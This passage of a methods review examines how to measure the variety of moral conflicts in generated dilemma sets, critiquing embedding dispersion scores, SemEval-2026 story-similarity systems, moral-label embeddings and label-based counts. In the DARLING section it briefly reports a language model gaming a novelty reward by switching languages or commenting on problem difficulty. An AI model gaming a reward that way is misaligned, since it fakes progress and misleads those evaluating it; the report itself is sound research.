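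### Rules as a source of variety

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also uses t-SNE, but adds numbers that are easier to interpret. C-VARC is a collection of 257,609 short rules of conduct, sorted under twelve values that the Chinese government promotes. For each value, a model wrote 100 scenarios from the value's name alone and another 100 from the name plus one of five rules, with 20 scenarios per rule. The scenarios written with rules formed more clearly separated clusters in the t-SNE plot. Adding rules also raised the average distance between scenarios for the same value from 0.71 to 0.78.

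The researchers infer that rules lead to more varied scenarios, which is probably true, but the rules also determine the topics. The civility rules concern historic buildings, traditions, respect for the elderly, literary museums and support for Hitler. With five groups of 20 scenarios, 81% of all pairs combine scenarios from different rules. An average distance of 0.78 could therefore result from a distance of 0.83 between rules and only 0.57 within a rule, and the scenarios for any single rule would then be quite repetitive.

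For the rule of law, the distance rose from 0.44 to 0.80, so the value's name alone had probably produced similar scenarios repeatedly. Dispersion scores are good for finding this kind of repetition. Wu and colleagues found it in their training data too. The average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.87 in 5,000 user queries written from value names and 0.70 in 5,000 written with rules. Distinct-2 was higher for the queries written with rules, at 0.163 compared with 0.114.

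Two models also scored 3.0 and 12.8 percentage points higher on a Chinese moral benchmark when trained on the rule-based queries than when trained on the others. Wu and colleagues note that this doesn't show diversity caused the improvement.

### Searching for rules that conflict

C-VARC also tries to find conflicts directly. The researchers first kept pairs of rules with a cosine similarity above 0.5, so that both rules might apply to the same situation. A classifier then read the two rules in each pair together and estimated the probability that one contradicts the other, and the researchers kept pairs above 0.8. A language model wrote five dilemmas for each of the 80,901 remaining pairs, 404,505 in total.

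This division of labour is sensible because the encoder identifies topics well and is fast enough to narrow down the 33 billion possible pairs. The slower classifier then checks the remaining pairs for opposition, which cosine similarity can't identify. Without the first step, the classifier would have to examine many unrelated pairs of rules.

The difficulty is that contradiction and moral conflict are different things. These are four of the pairs that passed both filters:

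| Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Cosine | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should value human life over animal life. | All species deserve to survive. | 0.63 | 0.997 |
| Respect everyone. | You should respect dogs. | 0.56 | 0.991 |
| Respecting employer's property is important. | You should respect your own property. | 0.64 | 0.899 |
| It is important to stay humble. | Maintaining honor is also important. | 0.54 | 0.815 |

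The first two rules can conflict, for example when someone must choose between farmland for hungry people and the habitat of a rare animal. Anyone can respect both people and dogs, yet the classifier rates those rules as almost as likely to contradict each other.

The method probably misses many real conflicts too. "Doctors should keep their patients' secrets" and "People should be warned of danger" can both be true. They conflict in text A only because the patient has an infection he could pass to his wife, and the classifier isn't given these details. The two rules are also about different topics, so the cosine filter might remove the pair before the classifier compares them.

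The language model that writes the dilemmas can fix some poor pairs of rules by inventing circumstances in which they conflict. Three people assessed a sample of 100 dilemmas, with an average agreement of 88.7%. This is encouraging about individual dilemmas, but it is little evidence of how many different conflicts the set contains. Five dilemmas share each pair of rules, and different pairs can pose the same conflict. For example, ten phrasings of one rule and ten of an opposing rule can form 100 pairs, and so 500 dilemmas. Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicate rules, but they identified them by comparing weighted word counts, which misses many paraphrases.

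To show that the dilemmas involve real trade-offs, the researchers gave 10,998 of them to 17 models. In 65.4%, at least two models chose differently. However, 17 models would produce about that much disagreement even if each one independently departed from a common answer in just 6% of dilemmas. Some disagreements are clearly more substantial. In one dilemma, the DeepSeek models put personal safety first, while the GPT and Llama models chose to help someone at risk.

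Wu and colleagues also point out that the models chose the two rules about equally often overall. But the order of the rules in each pair is presumably arbitrary, so the totals would balance even if every dilemma had an obvious answer, with the first rule chosen in half of them and the second in the rest. The share of models that choose each option within a single dilemma would be more informative.

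### What a few cases can support

Of these projects, only the comparison of novelists reports both a dispersion score and a separate count of values for the same sources. Its five sources, with 25 dilemmas each, are enough to show that the two measures can disagree, but not to estimate how often they do. The projects are also not a random sample of dilemma sets, since their authors published enough detail for others to check. Less documented sets may be better or worse.

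The evidence supports some of the published claims about variety of setting and about repetition, but it doesn't establish how many conflicts any of the sets contains. The researchers already had better information about that, because they generated their texts from value pairs, value concepts or pairs of rules. Counting these would overstate the variety where two names mean the same thing, and understate it where one value pair covers cases that differ in a decisive detail. But a reader can judge whether two labels mean the same thing much more easily than they can tell from a cosine similarity of 0.92 whether two texts pose the same conflict.

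## Can a different embedding follow the conflict rather than the topic?

General-purpose encoders place texts mainly by topic because their training rewards it. Different training, or a different input to the same encoder, might give the conflict more weight. The closest large test of this idea uses stories instead of dilemmas.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on narrative similarity, part of an annual series in which research teams work on the same language problems with the same data. Given one story, the *anchor*, a system has to choose which of two candidates is more like it in theme, course of action and outcome, regardless of setting. In the anchor of the example for annotators, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds and returns it. In the first candidate, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself after a long search. In the second,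 Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen fishes it out with a magnet and returns it. The second is the right answer, although a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is. This kind of similarity is close to what psychologists of analogy call relational similarity.

The stories are Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. Each of the 1,039 triples has an anchor story and two candidates, and at least two people judged each triple. In one track of the competition, a system could read all three stories together. In the other, it had to turn each story into a vector without knowing the triples, and the candidate whose vector was closer to the anchor's counted as its answer. Each track had 400 test triples.

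| Method | Track | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | both | 50% |
| Word overlap (Jaccard index) | direct comparison | 56.25% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | embedding | 58.5% |
| e5, a general-purpose encoder | embedding | 66.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | direct comparison | 67% |
| Best embedding system | embedding | 72% |
| Best direct-comparison system | direct comparison | 78% |

With 400 triples, each of these scores has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points. MiniLM is therefore better than guessing, but not reliably better than counting shared words. The encoder e5 did well without special training on stories, so ordinary embeddings capture something about plots. The gap between the best systems in the two tracks may overstate the advantage of direct comparison, because one entry in the direct-comparison track used only distances between off-the-shelf embeddings and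 got 73.5% right.

All these figures come from deliberately hard cases. Language models had solved most triples easily in a pilot, so Hatzel and colleagues kept only the triples on which two models disagreed. People found these hard too, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator is right about 78% of the time, the same as the best system, and that at most 89% of the final labels are correct.

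It is also unclear how much the better embeddings still relied on topic. Across the competing systems, accuracy correlated at 0.67 with how well a story's nearest neighbours predicted its genre. Stories of one genre often share a plot, so a good story embedding should group them to some extent. But a system could also gain accuracy by recognising crime or romance. An encoder for dilemmas could likewise gain accuracy by recognising hospitals, where many conflicts about consent and scarce treatment arise.

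### Embedding a description instead of the text

The simplest remedy is to keep the encoder and change its input. A language model first writes a short description of the text's structure, without names or places, and the encoder embeds that description. For text A, about the doctor whose patient could infect his wife, the description might be "A professional bound to secrecy learns of a danger to an unsuspecting third party". Text B, about the accountant and the boiler, could get the same description, in which case any encoder would put the two at the same point.

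Erana, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's winning embedding system in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4*. They tried embedding full stories and embedding the theme, the course of action and the outcome separately. The course of action alone worked best, with 72% of triples correct. But the runner-up got only three fewer of the 400 triples right (71.25%), using the same Gemini encoder and a purely mathematical correction that removes the average vector and the directions in which the vectors vary most. A stronger encoder may therefore explain much of the winner's lead over e5.

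The choice of what to extract matters, and asking people what they care about may not settle it. Annotators marked the theme as important in 98.6% of their decisions and the course of action in 69.5%, yet the course of action predicted their choices better. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, combined the full story with all three parts. On development data, equal weights scored 62.5%, less than the 65% for the full story alone. Weights tuned on the same data scored 72.5%, but the system scored 68.75% on the test.

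Accuracy also depends on which language model writes the descriptions. When Tran and Dinh used o3-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was about six points higher with the encoder MPNet but 2.5 points lower with LaBSE.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used extraction to measure variety, which is closer to the purpose of a dispersion score. The study took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with two human-written stories, and had ten language models write two stories per prompt. GPT-5 extracted the themes, actions and outcomes, and Gemini's encoder embedded them. On 100 triplets, these embeddings matched 82% of human judgments about which candidate was closer to the reference story, while two annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

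Forty-six of those triplets were easy because they offered a choice between a story by a person and one by a model, and always choosing the model's story would match 88% of people's judgments. The embeddings also matched 88%. A better test is the 36 triplets in which two models wrote the candidates and a person or a third model wrote the reference. The embeddings matched 71% of judgments on these, nearly as high as the 75% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. In the 11 of these triplets with a human reference story, though, the embeddings did no better than chance.

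The method found a large difference between people and models when applied to all the stories. D K and Hatzel looked at triplets in which one candidate had the same source as the reference and the other didn't. When the reference and the matching candidate both came from people, the embeddings picked the matching candidate 30.8% of the time. When both came from the same model, the figure was 62.6% for the most varied model and around 90% for the most repetitive ones. Two human stories usually have different authors, so these figures don't show that one person would be more varied than one model. Telling the models to make each story as different as possible from the earlier ones helped little. If dilemmas behave like stories, asking a model for a different dilemma may mostly change the setting.

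All the stories in a triplet answered the same prompt, so their topics were roughly the same. The experiment therefore shows that extraction can reveal repeated plots on one topic, but it is weaker evidence that extraction can match plots across topics. D K and Hatzel compared the extracted embeddings with a language-model judge and a small trained model, but not with embeddings of the full stories, so the benefit of extraction itself is unknown.

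Dilemmas would need a different kind of description, because they usually stop before the agent acts and so have no outcome. Text C, in which the patient could not infect his wife, also has the same course of action as A, since in both a doctor learns something about a patient and has to decide whether to tell. The description must therefore state the considerations on each side. If C is described as posing "no danger to a third party", it still differs from A by one small word. If it is described as a choice between secrecy and a wife's wish to know about her husband's health, an encoder has more to distinguish the two texts by. But to write that description, the language model must already have identified the conflict, and a researcher could count its answers as labels without embedding them.

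### Subtraction and retraining

Another remedy is to subtract the unwanted kind of similarity. To find suitable candidates for each anchor, Hatzel and colleagues used story-emb, an encoder that they had previously built from e5 to give less weight to names. They assumed that its similarities still contained some ordinary sentence similarity, and removed part of it:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{story}}(a,b)-\beta\,\text{sim}_{\text{sentence}}(a,b)^{\alpha}$$

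Here $\text{sim}_{\text{sentence}}$ is the similarity according to the original e5. They set β to 0.5 and α to 1.5 or 2. The exponent concentrates the penalty on texts that are very alike on the surface. With α = 2, the penalty is 0.41 for a sentence similarity of 0.9 and 0.13 for a similarity of 0.5.

A simplified version shows when this works. Suppose the ordinary similarity of two texts is S + C, where S comes from the setting and C from the conflict, and a specialised encoder gives aS + bC with b larger than a. Subtracting β times the first from the second, with α = 1, leaves

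$$(a-\beta)S+(b-\beta)C$$

If β equals a, the setting drops out. A smaller β leaves some of it in, and a larger β makes the coefficient of S negative, so two dilemmas look more alike simply because their settings differ. Even with the right β, only (b − a)C is left, which is small when the two encoders are similar, so random errors in the similarities could easily exceed it. Hatzel and colleagues used the subtraction only to select triples and did not enter it in the competition as a measure of similarity. Their own encoder scored 63.25%, lower than e5, probably because they had chosen the candidates to be hard for it.

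A third approach is to retrain the encoder on contrasting examples. The third-placed embedding system did this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and reached 70.5%. The three best systems used different methods and finished within 1.5 points of one another. The organisers offered 1,900 synthetic triples for training. To make each triple, a language model retold a story with the same events but new names, places and details, then wrote another only loosely inspired by the original.

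Tran and Dinh used the usual training penalty, but compared the anchor's similar text with one chosen dissimilar text instead of a whole batch. For dilemmas, A could be the anchor, B the similar text and C the dissimilar one. Suppose an encoder starts with a cosine of 0.3 between A and B and 0.95 between A and C. If the constant τ in the penalty is 0.1, the penalty is 6.5. If training changes the cosines to 0.8 and 0.4, it falls to 0.02. The organisers' loosely inspired stories are easier to tell apart than A and C, because almost everything in them may change. Truong and colleagues' negation training used contrasts more like A and C, and made the encoder worse at grouping texts by topic. That would matter much less for a measure of conflicts than for a search engine.

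Removing surface details before training is less reliable. Tran and Dinh replaced names with placeholders such as "Character_A", which raised MPNet's accuracy from 66.5% to 69.25% but lowered three other encoders' accuracy by 0.75 to 3.25 points. Replacing names would also barely affect text A, since its setting consists of a doctor, a patient and an infection.

### Embeddings trained on moral labels

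Some researchers have tried to make embeddings follow moral content directly. They mostly use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five or six *foundations*, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) used 35,108 tweets that annotators had labelled with the foundations each tweet upholds or violates. They compared an off-the-shelf encoder with two retrained versions, one trained on the tweets alone and one trained on both the tweets and their labels. Training with the labels moved tweets with the same labels together and tweets with different labels apart.

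Only the encoder trained with labels produced visible clusters of tweets by moral foundation. Park and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the words of a moral dictionary into ten groups by their embeddings, and measured *purity*, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their group. Purity was 0.71 with the labelled training, 0.56 off the shelf and 0.45 with the unlabelled training. The off-the-shelf vectors contained some information about foundations, but further training on moral texts raised purity only when it used human labels. *MoralCLIP* (2025) reports a similar benefit from labels for images and text. It builds moral similarity into the training objective, which reorganised the embedding space along moral dimensions.

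Labels did not remove the influence of topic in the embedding space Park and colleagues trained. Tweets about care were close to tweets about purity, apparently because both often mentioned God, especially in messages about hurricane relief. Tweets about betrayal and subversion shared the words *Obama* and *protest*. The tweets also express moral concerns one at a time or side by side, and a label such as "care and loyalty" doesn't show whether the two conflict.

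### Present in the vector, small in the distance

An encoder can represent moral information without grouping texts by it. *Value Entanglement* (2026) builds a direction for moral goodness in an off-the-shelf embedding space by subtracting the vectors of phrases such as "ethically depraved" from those of phrases such as "morally virtuous". Sentences' positions along this direction correlated at 0.82 with human ratings of their morality. But the cosine between two sentences depends on every direction in the space, not just this one.

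Suppose two conflicts lie 0.2 apart along one direction of the embedding, and texts with the same conflict vary along it with a standard deviation of only 0.02. A classifier that uses only this direction, with its threshold halfway between the conflicts, will almost never be wrong, because the threshold is five standard deviations from either centre. If setting and phrasing add a total variance of 0.7 in the other directions, the mean squared distance is about 1.40 between texts with the same conflict and 1.44 between texts with different conflicts. A dispersion score would therefore barely change if the texts covered both conflicts instead of one.

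Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for dilemmas in the internal states of small language models from the OLMo family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of the six moral foundations, and each dilemma had a matched neutral sentence. In a dilemma about care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector with a threshold. The probes averaged 94.2% accuracy.

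This does not show that the model separates the 15 pairs. Each probe learned to distinguish one type of dilemma from neutral text, so the probe for care and authority might respond just as strongly to a dilemma about loyalty and fairness. The accuracy is also inflated, since each probe was tested on only about four dilemmas and the average uses each probe's best result from 16 layers. A more direct test would be to train one classifier to identify the pair of foundations and try it on dilemmas in settings absent from its training data.

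The directions that the probes found are somewhat better evidence. The directions for two types of dilemma had an average cosine of 0.273 when the types shared a foundation and 0.196 when they did not. Random relabelling almost never produced a gap that large. The internal states therefore seem to carry some information about which foundations a dilemma involves, though dilemmas that share a foundation may also share subject matter.

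Reblitz-Richardson also found that each dilemma's two foundations accounted for about 12% of its direction, compared with 4% for foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Reblitz-Richardson attributes most of the rest to features specific to the conflict, such as the tension between two claims, but also suggests that much of it reflects the difference in style between short stories and plain statements rather than the conflict itself.

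In a separate experiment using sentences about single foundations, Reblitz-Richardson's probes distinguished each foundation's sentences from neutral ones almost perfectly. But when a clustering algorithm grouped the moral sentences by the distances between their vectors in a larger OLMo model, the groups had almost nothing to do with the foundations. The best match scored 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did not compare one foundation with another, but the result is still a reason not to assume that texts will cluster by what an accurate probe detects.

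If the setting dominates the distances, a researcher can try to erase it. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, did this for the source and the language of documents. Their method needs a label L for the unwanted feature of each text. It then finds the linear map P that changes the embeddings X as little as possible while removing all correlation with the label:

$$\min_P E\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(PX,L)=0$$

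In one search for matching documents in different languages, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, clusters of newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills also matched policy areas better, with purity rising from 0.35 to 0.51.

Many generated dilemma sets already have labels for the setting, so researchers could easily try this. In the earlier example with variances of 0.65 for setting, 0.05 for conflict and 0.05 for everything else, removing the setting completely would raise the conflict's share of the variance from 7% to 50%. The method should work best on sets that combine every conflict with every setting. In other collections, conflicts over scarce treatment tend to occur in hospitals, and as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, erasing a feature can distort content that is correlated with it. Labels like "medicine"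 also leave out most details of a setting, such as whether the patient has an infection or a broken leg, and the method cannot remove those missing details.

### From the right order to the right count

None of these experiments shows that an embedding can follow the conflict in a dilemma. A direct test could use triples like those in SemEval, with A as the anchor and B and C as the candidates. An encoder that matches dilemmas by topic would choose C almost every time and score far below 50%. Results from stories are a poor guide to how a better encoder would do on this test, because two plots usually differ in many events, while A and C differ in one fact. Training on value pairs or foundations might teach an encoder to separate A from C, but not to separate A from the version with a common cold, which has the same value pair.

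Even if an encoder got every such triple right, its dispersion would not count conflicts. Suppose it gives two dilemmas a cosine of 0.50 if they pose the same conflict and 0.45 if they do not. It would get every triple right, because the pair that shares a conflict always has the higher cosine. But a hundred retellings of one conflict would have a Vendi score of 19, and a hundred different conflicts would have a score of 24. Anyone who proposes an encoder for this purpose should therefore report its average cosine within and between conflicts, along with its accuracy on triples.

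## How can the conflicts themselves be counted, and how can the count be checked?

Cosines come in degrees, but a count of conflicts needs a yes or a no: two dilemmas either pose the same conflict or they don't. The direct way to decide is to write down what each dilemma makes the agent choose between and compare the descriptions. Researchers have tried most parts of such a method separately, some of them only on other kinds of text. The full procedure is a proposal:

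1. Decide which values and which details count, and publish the list.
2. For each dilemma, record the value behind each option and the listed details.
3. Put dilemmas with identical records into one group.
4. Report the number of groups, how evenly the dilemmas fall into them, and a table of settings by conflicts.

For text A, about the doctor whose patient could infect his wife, the record might be "confidentiality against preventing harm; the agent owes secrecy; the harm is possible but not certain". Text B, about the accountant and the boiler, gets the same record if no other details are included. The order of the two values doesn't matter, since swapping the options doesn't change the choice.

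### Number, evenness and a table

The number of groups can flatter a set in which one conflict takes up most of the texts. The exponential of the Shannon entropy corrects for this. If $p_k$ is the share of dilemmas in group k, the effective number of conflicts is

$$D=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Bigr)$$

The Vendi score uses the same function, but here it takes shares of labelled groups, and no embedding is involved. The four retellings of one conflict that had a Vendi score of 3.56 all go into one group, so D = 1. The four conflicts in one setting that scored 1.42 go into four groups of one, so D = 4. (This assumes that the labels are right, which is the hard part.)

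Here is an invented set of 100 dilemmas with a less even spread:

| Conflict | Hospital | Office | School | Home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality against preventing harm | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Taking people in turn against saving the likelier survivor | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Honesty against sparing distress | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Loyalty against reporting a wrong | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
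| Free choice against protection | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

The set has five conflicts but an effective number of 2.7. The same formula applied to the bottom row of the table gives 3.7 effective settings out of four, so the dilemmas are spread much more evenly across settings than across conflicts. All ten dilemmas about taking turns happen in a hospital, so their results could reflect either the conflict or the setting. Only confidentiality appears in every setting, and 11 of the 20 cells are empty.

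D counts conflicts only if every dilemma belongs to exactly one group. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) uses the same exponential in a general framework for the diversity of generated text, and the data illustrate what can go wrong. In this framework, the people concerned name the differences that matter to them, called *structures*. A scoring function rates from 0 to 1 how fully a text exhibits each structure, and the average scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the shares.

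Rios-Sialer tried the framework on love stories about a nurse, written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three language models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was same-sex or different-sex. When the story began with "the nurse and her partner", the average scores were 0.992 for a female nurse, 0.992 for a different-sex couple, and 0.007 each for a male nurse and a same-sex couple. Nearly all the stories are alike by these criteria, but the formula gives an effective number of 2.1 because each story counts towards two of the four structures.

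Counting values instead of conflicts has the same effect. If a hundred dilemmas all set confidentiality against preventing harm, the two values are equally common, so the effective number of values is 2. Each dilemma's label must therefore be the whole record, including both values and the details.

### Labels from the recipe and labels from the text

Researchers who generate dilemmas from lists already have much of the record they need to count conflicts. Naphade and colleagues store each dilemma's moral conflict, relationship, domain and complication alongside the text, which is enough for a settings-by-conflicts table. Their original 750 dilemmas include 25 for each of the six moral conflicts in each of the five domains. They then kept only the dilemmas that divided the judge models, which may have left unequal numbers. If loyalty against truth divides the judges more often than justice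 against mercy does, it will take up more of the final set. The table should therefore count the dilemmas that remain after filtering.

These labels record what the researchers asked for, and a model may write something else. In Rios-Sialer's experiment, the judges' average score for a female nurse was still 0.116 when a story had to continue from "the nurse and his partner". In some of these stories, Claude brought in a new man and turned the nurse into the woman he marries. A model can surely miss a requested value pair more easily than a pronoun.

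Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, checked the value pairs after generation. They took 19 values, such as achievement, security and tolerance, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which a person asks for advice, about eleven for each of 132 value pairs. Each scenario came with two short responses, one for each value. Three validators, which were other models or copies of the same ones, named the main value behind each response. Poole and Jahanbakhsh discarded a scenario unless each response clearly expressed one of its two intended values. The validators also checked whether the two sides conflict, whether both are defensible, and whether the wording favours one of them.

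This is close to what a conflict count needs, but it can miss decisive details, because a response can express a value that the facts don't support. In text C, the patient could not infect his wife. The response "Tell her, so that she can protect herself" still expresses concern for her safety, though she is in no danger. A validator who labels the responses could therefore give A and C the same value pair, and perhaps only the separate check for a real conflict would catch the mistake. For a count, the labeller should answer questions about the situation, namely who could come to harm, how likely that is, and what the agent has promised. The labeller should not see the intended pair, because it might suggest the answer.

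Most dilemmas also touch on more than two values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's validators could name up to four secondary values per side. With 19 values, there are 4,048 ways to choose them for each side, so hardly any two dilemmas would match if their secondary values had to match too. It makes more sense to match on the main values and to list separately the few details that matter.

Researchers can also label texts that weren't written from a list. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini review 10,000 requests from real chatbot users. It classified 92 as requests for advice and found a tension between central values in 23 of those.

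### Whose list of values?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the basic values are, and a count can only find conflicts between values on the list it uses. Schwartz's 19 values form 171 pairs. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only the 132 that combine values from different broad groups, on the grounds that values within a group are mostly compatible. But text A arguably sets being trustworthy against caring about other people's welfare, and Schwartz puts both under self-transcendence, so a set of dilemmas could cover all 132 pairs without including one like A.

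Another option is to build the list from what people say. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected the reasons that people and language models gave for their verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. A classifier extracted 3,783 different value expressions from these reasons. Many were far too specific, such as "emotional well-being of Michael", so the researchers embedded the expressions and had an algorithm group them into 73 clusters.

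The clusters were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means well separated and 0 means overlapping. Five people then moved expressions between clusters and merged the clusters that overlapped, and four of the five proposed the same final list of 60 values. That agreement is strong, but all five started from the same 73 clusters and might not have reached the same list independently.

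Russo and colleagues measured evenness with *normalised entropy*, which divides the entropy by its maximum, giving a result between 0 and 1. Averaged over dilemmas, it was 0.57 for people's reasons and 0.46 for the models'. If the maximum entropy is the logarithm of 60, these figures correspond to about ten and seven equally common values. They describe the reasons given for verdicts, not the conflicts in the dilemmas. Someone who writes "it's your money" appeals to autonomy but may not mention any competing value.

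Another experiment by Russo and colleagues suggests that the length of the list matters. They gave models samples of the values that people tend to cite on a dilemma's topic, then asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. When the samples used the 60 values, the share of model answers that found the behaviour acceptable differed from the share of people who did by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best method without such samples. Using the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory instead brought no improvement. The longer list evidently keeps distinctions that matter to people's judgements, though this doesn't show that 60 is the right number.

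Even 60 values would not separate A from the version with a common cold. A researcher can deal with this by counting at two levels, because entropy splits neatly:

$$D_{\text{conflicts}}=D_{\text{pairs}}\times D_{\text{versions within a pair}}$$

The last factor is the exponential of the average entropy within value pairs, where pairs with more dilemmas get more weight. A set of 100 dilemmas split equally between two value pairs, each with two equally common versions, gives 2 × 2 = 4. A set with four equally common value pairs and no variation within them gives 4 × 1 = 4. Both sets total 4, but the second is better for ranking values and the first is better for testing whether a model notices details. The dilemmas by Christensen and colleagues have one value pair and at most 16 versions of it. A reader who rejects the list of details can still use $D_{\text{pairs}}$.

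### What wrong labels do to the count

Suppose a record has five yes-or-no fields, and a labeller gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A hundred retellings of one conflict should form a single group, but only about 77 of them will get the correct record. The rest will scatter over several wrong ones, making about eight groups on average. The effective number is about 2.7, which is much less inflated than the raw count because most of the false groups are small.

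If three labellers err independently, a majority vote lowers the error rate for each field to 0.7%. The researcher then finds between three and four groups on average, with an effective number of about 1.2. But if all three make the same mistakes, the vote corrects none of them, and the researcher still finds eight groups, with an effective number of 2.7.

Models probably share many mistakes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's three validators were all OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini), and GPT-5 had also written some of the scenarios. Rios-Sialer's judges came from three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), which is better, although the companies train their models on much of the same text.

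When models label dilemmas, they may all make the mistake of relying too heavily on a few values. In the reasons that Russo and colleagues collected, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in models' reasons, against 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. If models also favor autonomy when they label dilemmas, they will file quite different conflicts under it. The count will then be too low, but it will look reliable because the models agree.

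So people should label at least a sample, though they are not a perfect standard either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that even trained annotators agree only moderately on which values a text expresses. In one of their checks, 51 people rated how strongly pieces of advice expressed given values, from 1 to 6. When a model had tailored its advice to two values, people gave those two an average of 4.62. They gave values unrelated to the scenario 3.24, which is near the middle of the scale, so they did not clearly mark those values as absent. Across all the ratings, people's scores correlated at 0.48 with a model's. These people rated advice rather than dilemmas, and questions about facts, such as how many people are in danger, should be easier to answer than questions about values.

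Researchers who publish a count should report how often labellers agree on whole records. If two labellers agree 90% of the time on each of five fields, and their disagreements are independent across fields, they agree on the whole record only 59% of the time.

### Asking whether two dilemmas are the same

A researcher could also skip the records and ask, for every pair of dilemmas, whether the two pose the same conflict. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for a similar task, predicting whether two answers are equivalent. For example, two jokes that both play on the double meaning of *bug* count as the same joke. The classifier is part of DARLING, a method that rewards language models for answers that are both good and different from one another. It was trained on human comparisons of pairs of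 answers to 1,100 prompts, and it was right 78% of the time on 100 prompts held back for testing.

Even this imperfect classifier detected a loss of variety that word counts missed. After ordinary training for quality, the number of different answers from a small Llama model fell from 5.28 to 2.08 per prompt. Distinct-4 fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, because the model was giving the same answers in different words.

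Li and colleagues also tried rewarding new four-word sequences directly. On maths problems, the model often raised its score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. It solved more problems when the reward used the classifier instead. DARLING also kept 5.49 different answers per prompt on general requests, though part of that success is to be expected because the reward and the test are both based on people's judgements from the same collection.

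Researchers would have to train a new classifier for dilemmas. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on answers to general requests and another on maths solutions, but neither was trained to recognise that a dilemma about a boiler and one about an infection can pose the same conflict. The new training pairs should include many like A and B, and many like A and C.

Turning pairwise answers into groups can also undercount the conflicts, because a few false matches can merge many groups. Suppose 100 dilemmas pose 100 different conflicts, and the classifier wrongly calls 1% of pairs the same. There are 4,950 pairs, so it makes about 50 false matches. If the researcher puts any two matched dilemmas in the same group, chains of false matches reduce the count to about 50 groups. At a false-match rate of 22%, all the dilemmas almost certainly end up in one group. Comparing each dilemma with a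 single representative of each existing group helps, but a 1% rate still leaves only about 70 groups.

Records don't form chains like this, because two dilemmas that have the same record as a third also have the same record as each other. A classifier may be more useful as a second opinion, for example on pairs whose records differ in only one field.

### A logic test for whether there is a conflict

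Before grouping dilemmas, it is worth checking that each one contains a conflict at all. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A language model translated each dilemma into a premise P, which describes the situation, and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. The dilemma passed if

- P and $D_1$ can be true together,
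- P and $D_2$ can be true together, and
- P, $D_1$ and $D_2$ cannot all be true together.

A text passes if the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. For text A, let d mean that the infection could reach the wife, and t that the doctor tells her. The premise is d. The duty of confidentiality is "not t", and the duty to prevent harm is "if d, then t". The doctor can fulfil the first duty by keeping quiet or the second by telling the wife, but because d is true she can't fulfil both, so A passes.

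In text C the premise is "not d". The duty to prevent harm then requires nothing of the doctor, and she fulfils both duties by keeping quiet. One word in the text is therefore enough to make C fail the test, which is the right result for this pair of duties.

But this depends on how the model translates the duties. If it writes the second duty as just "t", C passes as easily as A, because "t" and "not t" contradict each other whatever the facts. The prompt by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggests such opposed statements where the values conflict. For the test to be sensitive to decisive details, a prompt would have to ask for the conditions under which each duty applies.

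In one batch of 130 synthetic dilemmas, 101 (77.7%) passed. In 20 others, the agent could fulfil both duties, and the remaining nine had faulty translations. A failure doesn't always mean the story lacks a conflict. In eight of the nine faulty cases, one duty was impossible by itself, usually because it contradicted a fact in the premise. Of the 185 dilemmas from novels, 156 passed.

The worked example in the prompt has the same fault. A man steals bread for a starving child, and the premise states that he stole it. The duty to obey the law is written as "the bread is not stolen", which the premise rules out, so the example fails the second condition. The example should describe the choice the man faced instead of what he did. It would pass without that one statement, so someone should read the failed examples before deleting them.

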